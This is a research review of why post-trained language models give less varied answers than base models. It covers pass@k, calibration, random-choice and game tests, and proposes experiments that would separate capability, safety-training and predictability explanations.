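A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16). Training that raises its first-attempt success rate from 20% to 90% hardly changes pass@16.

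This is roughly what happened on the word problems over the whole of post-training. The Olmo 3 base model solved 56% on its first attempt and 95% within 16 attempts, while the final Think model solved 93% on its first attempt. When Karouzos and colleagues took the base model's most common answer from 16 attempts, it was right 80% of the time. Choosing that answer therefore achieves about two thirds of the gain from 56% to 93% without any post-training.

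On these problems, most of the gain from post-training could have come from getting the model to commit to its best guess rather than from adding knowledge. Harder problems leave more room for new ability. The final Instruct model solved 63% of geometry problems within 16 attempts, compared with 50% for the base model.

Committing to one answer also reduces accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, taking the majority answer made almost every model less accurate. Training removed some correct answers along with the errors, as the share of questions answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts fell from 28.5% for the base model to 19.6% for Instruct and 19.3% for Think.

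Karouzos and colleagues report that Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that base models do better than models trained with verifiable rewards when both have many attempts. This could happen if, for example, a base model had a 2% chance of solving any problem in a hard set on each attempt, while a trained model always solved half the problems and never solved the rest. With 16 attempts per problem, the base model would solve about 28% of the set and the trained model 50%. With 256 attempts, the base model would solve about 99% and the trained model still 50%. Sixteen attempts may therefore be too few to reveal what a model has lost.

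In an extreme case like this one, the trained model has lost correct answers that the base model could occasionally produce. That would count against the view that lower entropy only reflects greater capability. But a base model that needs hundreds of attempts is of little use unless something can identify the correct answer, and it may succeed by luck on problems with few possible answers.

#### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

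The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. This is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning does little harm by itself, because most of these models didn't become much more capable on these tests, and a model that has changed little should keep most of its variety whatever the training method. Their first-attempt accuracy on the word problems ranged from 50% to 61%, compared with 56% for the base model.

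The updated model trained on programming is a better test. Its first-attempt accuracy on HumanEval rose from 1.6% to 66.5%, while the average structural distance between its correct programs was 0.58, almost the same as the base model's 0.59. The base model's distance covers few problems, but this is some evidence that verifiable rewards can improve a model's ability without making its correct programs much more alike.

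Some models also lost much more variety than the averages suggest. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, three of the six RL-Zero models lost about half of the base model's variety. One of these, trained to follow checkable instructions, lost 45%, yet a judge preferred its answers to the base model's only 33% of the time. Better answers therefore don't explain this loss well, and neither does safety training, since the reward checked only whether the model had followed instructions.

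*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) treats the loss of variety under verifiable rewards as a problem of overtraining. The RL-Zero results suggest that the number of training steps isn't the only factor. The updated programming model trained for longer than the original, yet its outputs were more varied on all eight tasks outside reasoning and programming, though sometimes only slightly. On Alpaca, it kept 98% of the base model's variety, compared with 56% for the original.

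## Whether the lower entropy matches what the model knows

If greater capability explains why tuned models give less varied answers, their added certainty should come with added accuracy. Suppose a base model gives its most common answer to each question 60% of the time, and that answer is right on 60% of questions. After post-training, the model gives its most common answer 90% of the time, and that answer is right on 70% of questions. The gain in accuracy accounts for only 10 of the 30 points of added certainty. The other 20 need another explanation, such as training that rewards the model for giving its most likely answer more often.

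Researchers can make this comparison using human-written text, questions with known answers, and tasks with known probabilities, such as coin tosses.

### Entropy against log loss

Cao and colleagues measured the gap between entropy and log loss in four families of base models. They gave each model 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a solution to a programming problem, and had it generate up to 1,024 more. Entropy was higher than log loss, and the gap grew as the text got longer.

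Log loss is itself at least as high as the entropy of human text, so these models were more uncertain than good prediction requires. That leaves room for better prediction to lower their entropy, and we might expect larger models to have a smaller gap. To test this, Cao and colleagues fitted the formula

gap ∝ (model size)^s

The exponent s was about −0.05 for articles and stories and −0.3 for code. Making a model ten times larger therefore reduces the gap by about 11% for articles and stories and by half for code.

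Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model of rare words. Suppose the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α, and a generator becomes incoherent whenever it produces a token that it saw only once in training. With m training tokens, the chance of producing such a token at each step is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). They measured α as about 1.5 for code and 1.1 for stories. A thousand times as much data would then cut the chance by a factor of ten for code but only by half for stories, because more stories keep introducing new rare words. The predicted exponents are close to the measured ones, but they say that three datasets are too few to establish the link.

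On ordinary text, the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, improved somewhat faster with size (exponents around −0.13) than Llama 2 and Pythia (around zero). Cao and colleagues speculate that the newer models' developers finished pretraining on higher-quality, less diverse data. If so, part of the improvement comes from more regular text rather than size.

Instruction tuning lowered entropy substantially, which increasing model size had mostly not done, but it also raised log loss. In the Qwen2.5 family, entropy fell more and log loss rose more in larger models, and the largest models ended up with entropy below their log loss. This pattern with size did not hold in every family.

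As with Li and colleagues' RLHF models, the rise in log loss is evidence that better prediction didn't cause the lower entropy, since a better predictor would have a lower log loss on people's text. Lowering the temperature also reduces entropy and raises log loss, as instruction tuning does, but it adds no knowledge. In the earlier example of a sentence that people continue in four ways, a temperature of 0.5 lowers a perfectly matched model's entropy from 1.85 bits to 1.56 and raises its log loss from 1.85 to 1.96. The model still ranks the four continuations in the right order, so a rise in log loss doesn't show that a model has lost knowledge.

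The result also does not show whether the tuned models became better at solving problems. A model that reliably solves a programming problem by one method will still have a high log loss on programmers' solutions that use other methods.

Cao and colleagues also prove that, in principle, a procedure can lower entropy to the level of log loss without raising log loss. It adjusts the probability p(v) of each candidate token v according to how uncertain the text after it would be:

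p′(v) ∝ p(v)^(1 + a) × exp(−a F(v))

F(v) is the expected entropy, in nats, of everything that would follow v, and a sets the strength of the adjustment. If two tokens are equally likely but one leads to 20 nats of further entropy and the other to 25, setting a to 0.1 changes their probabilities to 62% and 38%. The proof assumes that another model can learn to predict F accurately. The procedure is far too slow to use, since it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token. But it suggests that models could write steady, coherent text without the rise in log loss that instruction tuning brings.

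### Comparisons with the variety of human writing

*Entropy in Large Language Models* (Scharringhausen, 2026) compares models' writing with people's writing and speech. Scharringhausen asked 18 models for essays on about a thousand topics, including countries, apples and mammals. The essays had an estimated entropy of 0.57 to 0.62 bits per word, depending on which temperatures he included. The figure was 0.72 for a collection of written American English and 1.26 for transcribed speech.

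The direction of the difference fits other findings, but the estimates aren't reliable. An entropy of 0.72 bits per word would mean that writers effectively choose between fewer than two words at each point. Some estimates for the highest temperature were negative, which is impossible for this kind of entropy, and Scharringhausen acknowledges that the samples were too small for the method. The study also compares essays written to one formula with texts of every genre. It doesn't include base models, so it can't show whether post-training lowered the entropy.

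Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, studied base models whose training data is public. They took short openings from the data and compared the original continuations with those written by OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo. Their measure starts from a table K of the similarities between texts, based on embeddings. Dividing K by the number of texts n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ add up to one, and its entropy is

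H(K/n) = −Σ λ log λ

The exponential of this entropy is n for n texts that have nothing in common and 1 for n identical texts. Wu and Farnia calculate the entropy of the openings together with their continuations, then subtract the entropy of the openings alone. The exponential of the result is roughly the number of distinguishable continuations after accounting for the openings.

With 20,000 samples, OLMo's continuations scored 297 even with unrestricted sampling, compared with 339 for its training data. Pythia's continuations scored 242 and its data 263, while GPT-Neo's scored 239 and its data 260. The continuations therefore scored 8 to 12% lower than the data. They were only two to four tokens long, but the gap remained in every test with continuations of 16 to 64 tokens, and in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

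This is compatible with Cao and colleagues' finding that base models, including Pythia, have too much entropy, because the two studies measure different things. For example, greedy decoding always gives the same continuation for a given opening, so its output entropy is zero, yet OLMo's greedy continuations scored 219 on Wu and Farnia's measure. That measure also reflects differences between continuations of similar openings, and it depends on how much those continuations differ in content.

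A model can have high entropy per token and still produce a narrow range of content. Suppose people complete a sentence with the names of 100 real villages, while a model often makes up plausible names. Each made-up name adds to the token entropy, but if the embeddings place all of these names close together, the model will seem less varied than the people. Length also matters, because much of the excess entropy that Cao and colleagues found builds up over hundreds of tokens. This account is plausible, but confirming it would require measuring token entropy and embedding diversity on the same texts.

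Wu and Farnia's result means some narrowing of content may occur before post-training, when neither safety training nor example answers could cause it. The result isn't good evidence for greater capability either, because a model that has failed to learn the rarer names and phrases in its training data will also produce less variety than the data contains.

### Confidence and accuracy

Questions with known answers allow a more direct check of whether a model's certainty is justified. A calibration plot shows the model's confidence on the horizontal axis and how often it is right on the vertical axis. The points lie along the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident.

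The best-known early case is GPT-4, whose calibration OpenAI plotted before and after post-training in its 2023 technical report. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. It adds that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token.

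In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the test to answers in the model's own words. They asked a model each question 50 times at a temperature of 1 and grouped the answers by meaning. They measured the model's confidence as the share of answers in the largest group, then checked whether that group's answer was correct.

They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly in a phrase or a sentence. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

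This strongly supports part of the capability explanation. If models are calibrated at every level of accuracy, those that are right more often must also be more confident on average. So among base models answering this kind of question, the fall in entropy matches what they know.

Many instruction-tuned models, by contrast, were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version with DPO added, which was clearly miscalibrated. The comparison covers only one model, but the result fits their theory of where calibration comes from.

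The theory is that log loss penalises overconfidence. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its top answer when that answer is right 60% of the time. Treating the question as a choice between that answer and all others, its average loss is 0.70 nats. Lowering the confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.67. Training should make such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts to write. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

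Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so the theory predicts that it also produces calibrated models, at least on questions like those in the training data. DPO and reinforcement learning use other objectives. A reward of one point per right answer favours always giving the answer that is 60% likely to be right, much as in Christiano's argument about saying "Probably". Overconfidence in sampled answers may therefore come from a policy of always giving the best guess, without any change in what the model knows. When a model is more certain than it is accurate, the extra certainty isn't evidence that it knows more.

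However, base models that reasoned in writing before answering school word problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples. If post-training concentrated these models' answers, their accuracy would justify the added certainty. Tuned models that reasoned on the same problems were still underconfident, but they were overconfident on harder, competition-style mathematics. So for school mathematics, a tuned model's accuracy may fully justify the low entropy of its final answers.

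The theory also explains this. A model that has to work through a problem usually can't predict which answer it will reach, so training can't easily adjust its confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of each model's answers. Where the add-ons predicted well, the models also tended to be well calibrated.

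#### Results from 2026

More recent studies of open models support the same conclusion. *BaseCal* (2026) plots the calibration of Olmo 2 on trivia questions after successive stages of training and reports that post-training can cause systematic overconfidence. It then uses signals from the base model to recover better-calibrated confidence from the tuned model's internal states. If that works, the tuned model still contains information about its uncertainty that its answers no longer show.

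*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data in three ways and measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.034, where 0 is perfect. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap by raising accuracy, but it did not fix the underlying miscalibration. Qwen's developers had already finished the model's original training with reinforcement learning, so the supervised fine-tuning result suggests that this method can later restore calibration lost during reinforcement learning. But the data also included exercises in which the model judged its own answers, which may have helped.

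The chat format is another source of excess confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* describes an experiment in which instruction-tuned models were much more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) treats this as a basic cause of miscalibration. Because the question and the answer stay the same, the model's knowledge can't explain the difference in confidence.

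Benchmark scoring rules probably add to the problem. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Developers who train for high scores will therefore encourage confident guesses, whether or not they also train for safety.

These results don't cover the leading closed models of 2026. Outsiders could apply Nakkiran and colleagues' method to those models because it needs only repeated answers, but many services ignore the temperature a user requests.

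### Choices that should be random

For some requests, the ideal probabilities are known in advance, and a more capable model should come closer to them. If a user asks for a random integer from 0 to 10, a fair choice among the eleven options has 3.46 bits of entropy. A model with much lower entropy is choosing more predictably than the user asked.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, collected 1,500 such integers from each of several versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They compared the base models with Meta's Llama-Instruct and with Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after its full training. All the tuned models strongly favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The base models also chose 7 more than any other number, but much less often than the tuned models did. By a standard measure,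 the tuned models' choices were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models' choices.

People also tend to pick 7, so a base model that predicted human text perfectly would favour it too. This helps to explain the base models' mild preference, and could be why the 70-billion-parameter base model was less even than the smaller one. Tuning then exaggerated the preference. As with text-davinci-002's preference for 97, safety training is an unlikely cause, and correctly interpreting the word "uniformly" would not lead a model to favour 7.

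West and Potts also raised the temperature of the 8-billion-parameter tuned models until their entropy at least matched the base model's. The tuned models still chose less evenly among valid answers than the base model did, because much of the added randomness went into invalid answers. Text-davinci-002 similarly produced nonsense at high temperatures.

#### Sequences

When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, their choices were more evenly spread, and three of the four tuned 70-billion-parameter models came closer to equal frequencies than the base model did. But they achieved this largely by avoiding repeats. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average and have none about once in 650 tries. The most common number of repeats was three for the base models and zero for all the tuned ones.

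An even count can therefore hide predictable choices. Someone who has seen nine different numbers from a tuned model has a good chance of guessing the tenth. *FLIPS* (2026) finds something similar in the models' probabilities. It asked models for random sequences made of two tokens and recorded how often they gave both tokens nearly equal probability. For most pairs, this happened less than 25% of the time, although 0 and 1 were an exception. The models mostly fixed the next token before any random draw, so a sequence could look random while following a pattern.

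#### Games that reward unpredictability

Random numbers are easy to get from ordinary software, so West and Potts also tested games in which predictable players lose. In rock paper scissors, the safest strategy is to play each move with probability 1/3. Their opponent had access to the model's probabilities and always played the move that beat its most likely choice. If a model plays rock with probability 0.5 and the other moves with probability 0.25 each, the opponent plays paper, and the model loses half the rounds, ties a quarter and wins a quarter. Its net score averages −25 per 100 rounds. If it plays rock 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly, the score falls to −85.

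In hide and seek, the model picked a hiding place and the opponent searched the most likely one. The table gives wins minus losses per 100 rounds.

| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu after supervised fine-tuning | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
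| Tulu after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu after full training | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model did best at both sizes and in both games. The larger Llama-Instruct won only 31% of hide and seek rounds, although choosing a place at random would have won about 86%. Supervised fine-tuning did little harm in rock paper scissors but a lot in hide and seek, so the damage from each stage depends on the task even within one training recipe.

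In rock paper scissors, tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, while the base models showed no consistent pattern. An opponent can exploit predictability like this, so a player with better grounds for its moves would have no reason to show it.

A better player of these games would spread its probability out, whereas a better model on multiple-choice tests puts more of its probability on one answer. The tuned models generally scored higher on standard benchmarks but lower on these games. The opponent can see the model's probabilities, which makes the test harder than an ordinary game, though an opponent could learn much of the same information by playing many rounds.

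#### Current commercial models

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) shows that strong preferences are still common in recent models. In July 2026, Bruckner gave 165 models ten simple requests in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, such as to toss a coin or to name a random letter, a random city or a favourite colour. Most models answered each request 30 times in each language at a temperature of 1, and the most expensive ones answered 15 times. He turned off written reasoning and left out models that didn't allow this.

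The median entropy was 1.00 bit, and the most common answer typically made up 71% of answers. In 2,040 of about 6,600 combinations of model, request and language, every answer was the same. Bruckner checked whether the services were replaying stored answers, which could also produce this repetition, and found no sign of it.

Qwen3-Max gave 42 all 30 times when asked in English for a random number between 1 and 100. Claude Sonnet 5's answers were concentrated on 47 and Llama 3.3's on 53, while GPT-4o mostly chose among 42, 37 and 57. Choosing each number with equal probability would give 6.64 bits of entropy, but 30 answers can show at most 4.9 bits, so comparing them with the ideal exaggerates the shortfall. The small sample doesn't explain why Qwen3-Max always gave 42, though. The overall median is harder to interpret because it includes coin tosses, for which the ideal is 1 bit, and favourite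 colours, for which a consistent answer is reasonable.

The models' preferences were stable but differed from one model to another. Bruckner compared sets of answers on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. Two halves of one model's answers were typically 0.075 apart, and answers from different models 0.489 apart. He uses these preferences as fingerprints to check whether a service is running the model it advertises.

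If greater knowledge led models to a particular number, capable models should agree on it, as they do on the capital of France. But one model prefers 47 and another 53, which looks more like an accident of training. Bruckner tested no base models, so we can't tell from his results how much of the concentration post-training added. The experiments on Llama 3.1 compare base and post-trained models, but only in an older family.

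#### Whether users mind which number they get

A defender of the capability explanation might reply that these tests require something few users want. Someone who needs a number to fill in a form doesn't care whether it is 47 or 12. The repetition doesn't harm that user, as with the baby name that every family gets, and it isn't a mistake in the way that naming the wrong capital would be.

For many requests this is a fair defence of the model's behaviour. It fails when other people must not be able to guess the answer, as with a raffle, a password or a game. Even then, a capable model with access to software could run a random number generator. It might write the same line of code every time, with almost no entropy in its own text, and the program would still give the user a properly random number.

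But the reply doesn't help to explain why the entropy fell. If the user doesn't mind which number they get, the model has no reason to prefer one, and knowing more about numbers wouldn't give it a reason. So a preference for 47 can be harmless without reflecting anything the model knows.

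## Experiments that would separate the explanations

Most studies so far compare models that differ in several ways at once, so their results often fit more than one explanation. An experiment can separate the explanations if they predict different outcomes. The table shows what each one predicts for the change from a base model to its post-trained version, assuming nothing else affects the outcome.

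| Outcome | Capability | Safety training | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy on questions with one right answer | Falls as accuracy rises | Hardly changes | Falls, even where the answer is wrong |
| Entropy on questions with many good answers | Falls only as bad answers disappear | Falls where some answers are sensitive | Falls towards the variety of the training examples |
| Entropy on tasks with a known random distribution | Moves towards the correct value | Hardly changes | Moves towards whatever the examples favour |
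| Entropy on requests near safety limits | Hardly changes | Falls sharply | Falls only if the example replies are alike |
| Log loss on people's text | Falls | Rises on harmful or contested text | Rises on text unlike the examples |
| Accuracy | Rises | Stays level, or falls through needless refusals | Doesn't depend on how varied the examples are |
| Variety recovered by prompting | Brings back mistakes | Brings back harmful answers | Brings back good answers |

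The tests that best separate the explanations are questions with many good answers and requests for random choices, because greater knowledge is little reason for a model's entropy to fall on them. Log loss is a weaker test. It should fall if the model has become a better predictor of text, but it can rise if the model has only learned to commit to its best guess, as Christiano described. If prompting fails to restore variety, that result is also hard to interpret, since long training on one-sided examples can leave a model unable to give the other side even when asked.

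### A factorial experiment

A factorial experiment tests every combination of several factors. Researchers could start from one family of base models with 1, 7 and 30 billion parameters, all trained on the same text, and post-train each size with eight recipes. The recipes would cover every combination of safety data or none, narrow or broad examples, and rewards for correctness or none.

In the recipes with safety data, a tenth of the fine-tuning examples pair a harmful or sensitive request with a safe reply. The other recipes replace these with harmless requests and ordinary answers, so the number of examples stays the same. The safe replies need to be about as varied as the other examples in their recipe. Publicly available safety datasets are repetitive, so adding one unchanged would also make the data narrower, and we couldn't separate the effect of safety training from the effect of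 narrower data.

To vary breadth without changing quality, researchers could collect many answers to each prompt from different people and models and have raters score them. The broad set would include every kind of good answer and the narrow set only one kind, with the same prompts, average score and average length in both. Springer and colleagues came close to this when they changed only the number of topics or personas in a set of stories, but they didn't vary safety data or rewards. Their annotation-anchored training could serve as an extra condition, because it made the variety of personas in the model's stories almost independent of the variety in the data.

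The recipes with correctness rewards add reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. The other recipes need a stage of the same length in which the scoring program scores attempts at random, because reinforcement learning can narrow a model's outputs without teaching it anything. In a test by GX-Chen and colleagues, models settled on one of two numbers that earned the same reward. If random rewards lower entropy as much as correctness rewards do, greater capability isn't the cause.

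Prompts, chat format and the number of training steps stay fixed throughout. Preference tuning is best left out at first, because a rater's choice can reflect correctness, safety and familiarity at once.

#### Comparing models at the same accuracy

Models trained with different recipes for the same number of steps will differ in accuracy, which will explain some of the difference in their entropy. Comparing these models therefore measures the whole effect of a recipe. To measure the part that accuracy doesn't explain, researchers should also save checkpoints during training and compare those that are equally accurate.

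*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compares two versions of Olmo 3 that each solved about 49% of algebra problems. One had gone straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, and the other was the final Think model with its written reasoning switched off. The average distance in meaning between correct answers was 0.119 for the first and 0.055 for the second. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy by 15 points for the first model and by 7 for the second. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the developers trained the Think model to answer with written reasoning.

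Matched models should have similar success rates on each problem, not just the same average accuracy. A model that always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest has the same average as one that solves every problem half the time. Uncertainty about whether an answer will be right contributes no entropy for the first model and 1 bit per problem for the second.

#### Reading the results

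The numbers in this table are invented. They give the semantic entropy, in bits, of the largest model's stories after each training recipe, assuming the base model's stories have 7.0 bits.

| Examples | No safety data or correctness rewards | Safety data only | Correctness rewards only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 6.6 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Narrow | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

The main effect of a factor is the difference in average entropy between all recipes with it and all recipes without it. Recipes with broad examples average 6.45 bits and those with narrow examples average 4.15, so narrowing the examples lowers entropy by 2.3 bits. Safety data and correctness rewards each lower it by 0.2 bits. This pattern would support the predictability explanation. Even the recipe with only broad examples loses 0.4 bits, perhaps because the model stops writing incoherent stories. Raters could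 check whether it does.

If safety data instead lowered entropy on ordinary stories by 2 bits, whether the safety examples were broad or narrow, that would strongly support the safety explanation. A drop only on requests near safety limits would support a much narrower version of it. A large drop from correctness rewards would support the capability explanation if most of the lost answers were wrong or poor and the effect disappeared at equal accuracy. If correct answers also became more alike, the removal of errors could not fully explain the drop.

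An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training on narrow examples reduces entropy by 1.2 bits in the smallest model and 2.3 bits in the largest, while training on broad examples reduces it by the same amount at every size. The larger model would then be losing more variety because it learns the narrow data more thoroughly. If larger models lost more entropy even with broad examples, and their remaining answers were better, that would support the capability explanation.

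For requests near safety limits, the most important result is how the effect of safety data depends on breadth. If training on varied safe replies prevented harmful answers just as well as training on repetitive ones, but left the model with several more bits of entropy, most of the usual collapse into stock refusals would come from the repetition rather than the safety goal.

Large interactions between causes would also limit how precisely researchers could attribute the drop in entropy to each one. If narrow examples alone removed 1 bit of entropy, safety data alone removed 1 bit, and the two together removed 4, then 2 of the 4 bits would depend on both causes, and any division of those 2 bits between them would be arbitrary.

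Each recipe needs several training runs, because runs of the same recipe can give different results. Three runs per recipe give 24 models of each size, and each main effect compares 12 of them with the other 12. If repeated runs differ with a standard deviation of 0.3 bits, the standard error is 0.3 × √(1/12 + 1/12) = 0.12 bits for a main effect and twice that for an interaction. A safety effect of 0.2 bits, as in the table, would be hard to distinguish from no effect. The three sizes would take 72 training runs, which is expensive at 30 billion parameters.

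### A cheaper version with public models

Researchers can avoid training their own models by measuring ones whose developers published a version after each stage. Karouzos and colleagues did this for Olmo 3 with 16 answers per prompt. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), which proposes a measure of diversity, uses four versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2: the base model and the models after supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Testing both families could show whether a result holds for more than one training pipeline.

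The OLMo 2 test gives the base model plain prompts and the other versions prompts in their chat template. Its comparison of the base model with the fine-tuned one therefore mixes the effect of training with that of the template, which can reduce variety by itself. A better test would run every version in both formats. It could also add a few example answers to the base model's prompt to show the kind of reply expected. Examples also narrow a base model's answers, so the results should be reported with and without them.

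Public versions of a model can show at which training stage variety falls in a particular pipeline, but not what would have happened with different data. The Olmo 3 Think and Instruct lines differ in several ways, and no version leaves out only the safety data. The effect of a stage also depends on the stages before it, so the small effect of preference tuning on the Think line doesn't show how preference tuning would affect a more varied model. Karouzos and colleagues call for experiments that change the data directly.

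Olmo 3's training data is public, so researchers could replace the safety examples in the fine-tuning data with ordinary ones and repeat supervised fine-tuning on the smaller base model. Comparing the result with a model fine-tuned on the original data would test the safety explanation more directly than any comparison of published versions, though researchers would need to repeat both training runs to rule out chance.

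### Answer length and Canopy Entropy

Post-training usually makes answers longer, which can distort a comparison in either direction. Long answers reuse more words, so a count of distinct word sequences tends to make them look less varied, whereas whole-answer entropy adds up over every token. Cheng and colleagues include length explicitly in Canopy Entropy, their name for the whole-answer measure that rose for Gemma's stories and fell for its mathematics. It adds the entropy of each next-token distribution until the answer ends, counting the end marker as a possible token, and averages the totals over answers and prompts. For one prompt, it equals

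H(N, Y₁ … Y_N | x) = H(N | x) + H(Y₁ … Y_N | N, x)

where N is the length of the answer. H(N | x) is the uncertainty about when the answer will stop, and the other term is the uncertainty about its content once the length is known.

The result of dividing by length depends on how one averages. In an example from the paper, a model writes a 2-word essay half the time, choosing each word from 100 equally likely ones, and a 10-word essay otherwise, choosing each word from 2. The branching factor is about 14 if each essay gets equal weight but about 4 if each word does, because most of the words belong to the long essays. Researchers should therefore decide in advance whether they are studying a typical answer or a typical token.

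Cheng and colleagues also measured the correlation between answer length and entropy per token. In base models, longer answers to the same prompt usually had lower entropy per token. Tuning raised the correlation in 11 of 12 comparisons, including from −0.41 to 0.61 for Qwen3-8B on programming. Longer answers from tuned models were therefore not simply padded with predictable text.

Their main finding is that variety of meaning rises with entropy more steeply in tuned models than in base models. For each of 2,400 combinations of prompt and model, they measured the average distance in meaning between 100 answers, then estimated how it changed with entropy per token after allowing for length, task and model family. An increase of one standard deviation in entropy per token raised the log odds of this distance, treated as a number between 0 and 1, by 0.688 in base models and 2.011 in tuned ones.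 Starting from a distance of 0.20, that would bring a base model to 0.33 and a tuned model to 0.65.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that tuned models turn uncertainty about tokens into variety of meaning more efficiently. But the steeper slope also means that tuned models lose more variety when entropy falls. If entropy per token fell by one standard deviation, the distance would drop from 0.20 to 0.11 in the base model and to 0.03 in the tuned one. Tuning may also not explain the whole difference in slopes. Tuned models mostly have low entropy, so if variety rises quickly at low entropy and levels off at higher entropy, they would show a steeper slope even if both kinds of model followed the same curve. The result held in several other regressions, but the researchers call their work descriptive rather than causal.

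Researchers running the factorial experiment have to measure both entropy per token and variety of meaning, because the same fall in entropy can go with a small loss of variety in one model and a large loss in another.

### Tokenizers, sampling settings and chat formats

Model families divide text into tokens differently, which makes their entropy per token hard to compare. If the choice of a sentence carries 60 bits of entropy, a tokenizer that splits the sentence into 20 tokens gives 3 bits per token, and one that splits it into 25 gives 2.4. Comparisons between families should use entropy per whole answer or per character. The factorial experiment avoids this problem because all its models have the same tokenizer.

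The same change in sampling settings can make a model's answers more alike on one task and more varied on another. Karouzos and colleagues ran the Olmo 3 base model at a temperature of 1 with top-p at 0.7, and again at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95. The change lowered the average distance between its answers from 0.43 to 0.29 on one set of programming problems but raised it from 0.25 to 0.28 on one set of news summaries. No single correction could therefore work for every task. The main results should come from a temperature of 1 without truncation, with a second set at the settings users normally get.

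The entropy calculation can also introduce truncation. Mohammadi used only the five most likely tokens. Suppose one model divides all its probability equally among five tokens, while another divides half equally among those five and the other half equally among 500 others. The true entropies are 2.3 and 6.6 bits, but rescaling the top five probabilities to add up to one gives 2.3 bits for both models. Cheng and colleagues used the top 100 tokens and found similar patterns with 5,000.

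Even with identical settings, a base model and a tuned model may treat the same prompt as different tasks. Cheng and colleagues gave base models a problem about an overworked student and asked for a creative solution. Llama 3.1 8B continued the text with a question about how she could decide what to do, and Gemma-3-12B added rules for judging the answers. The researchers call these "completion traps". When some programming prompts ended with the marks that close a block of code, base models often took them as the end of the document and wrote nothing until the researchers removed them. Tuned models given an unfinished sentence sometimes commented on it or asked what the user wanted instead of continuing it. Researchers should count how often each model attempts the intended task and report entropy separately for those answers.

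### Grouping answers by meaning

Different measures of meaning can give different results for how much variety a model has lost. On questions about contested values, the average embedding distance between answers fell from 0.41 in the Olmo 3 base model to 0.09 in the final Think model. A measure of contradiction between answers hardly changed, falling from 1.09 to 1.04. Values above 1 mean that answers contradict each other more than they agree. The Think model's answers were more similar in content and phrasing but still made incompatible claims. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was expressing different views or was just inconsistent.

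Embedding distances are also hard to compare between tasks. Cheng and colleagues found that, after controlling for length and entropy, stories scored as less varied than sentence completions, and mathematical answers scored as more varied. This may reflect which features the embeddings capture more than how much the answers differ.

To compute semantic entropy, a researcher also has to choose how to assign a probability to each group of answers with the same meaning. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses the average log-probability per token, since the probability of a whole answer shrinks with length. This can change which group seems most likely. Suppose a model gives one answer of 2 tokens, each with probability 0.5, and another of 10 tokens, each with probability 0.8. The whole answers have probabilities of 0.25 and 0.11, so the short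 one gets 70% of the total. Averaging per token gives 0.5 and 0.8 instead, which lowers the short answer's share to 38%, even though a user would still see it more often. With enough samples, a researcher can avoid this problem by counting how often each meaning appears.

Researchers should fix the grouping rule before they see the results, and check by hand that it doesn't lump a base model's incoherent answers together.

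### Small samples

Small samples can't give high entropy estimates, even when the true entropy is high. The estimate from Bruckner's 30 answers could reach its maximum of 4.9 bits only if all the answers differed. If 30 numbers were drawn from 100 equally likely ones, the true entropy would be 6.6 bits, but some numbers would repeat by chance and the usual estimate would be about 4.6 bits. A standard correction adds (K − 1)/(2n) nats, where K is the number of different answers and n is the number of draws. Here it raises the estimate to about 5.2 bits, which is still too low. The error is larger for models whose answers vary more, so small samples make the gap between base and tuned models look smaller than it is.

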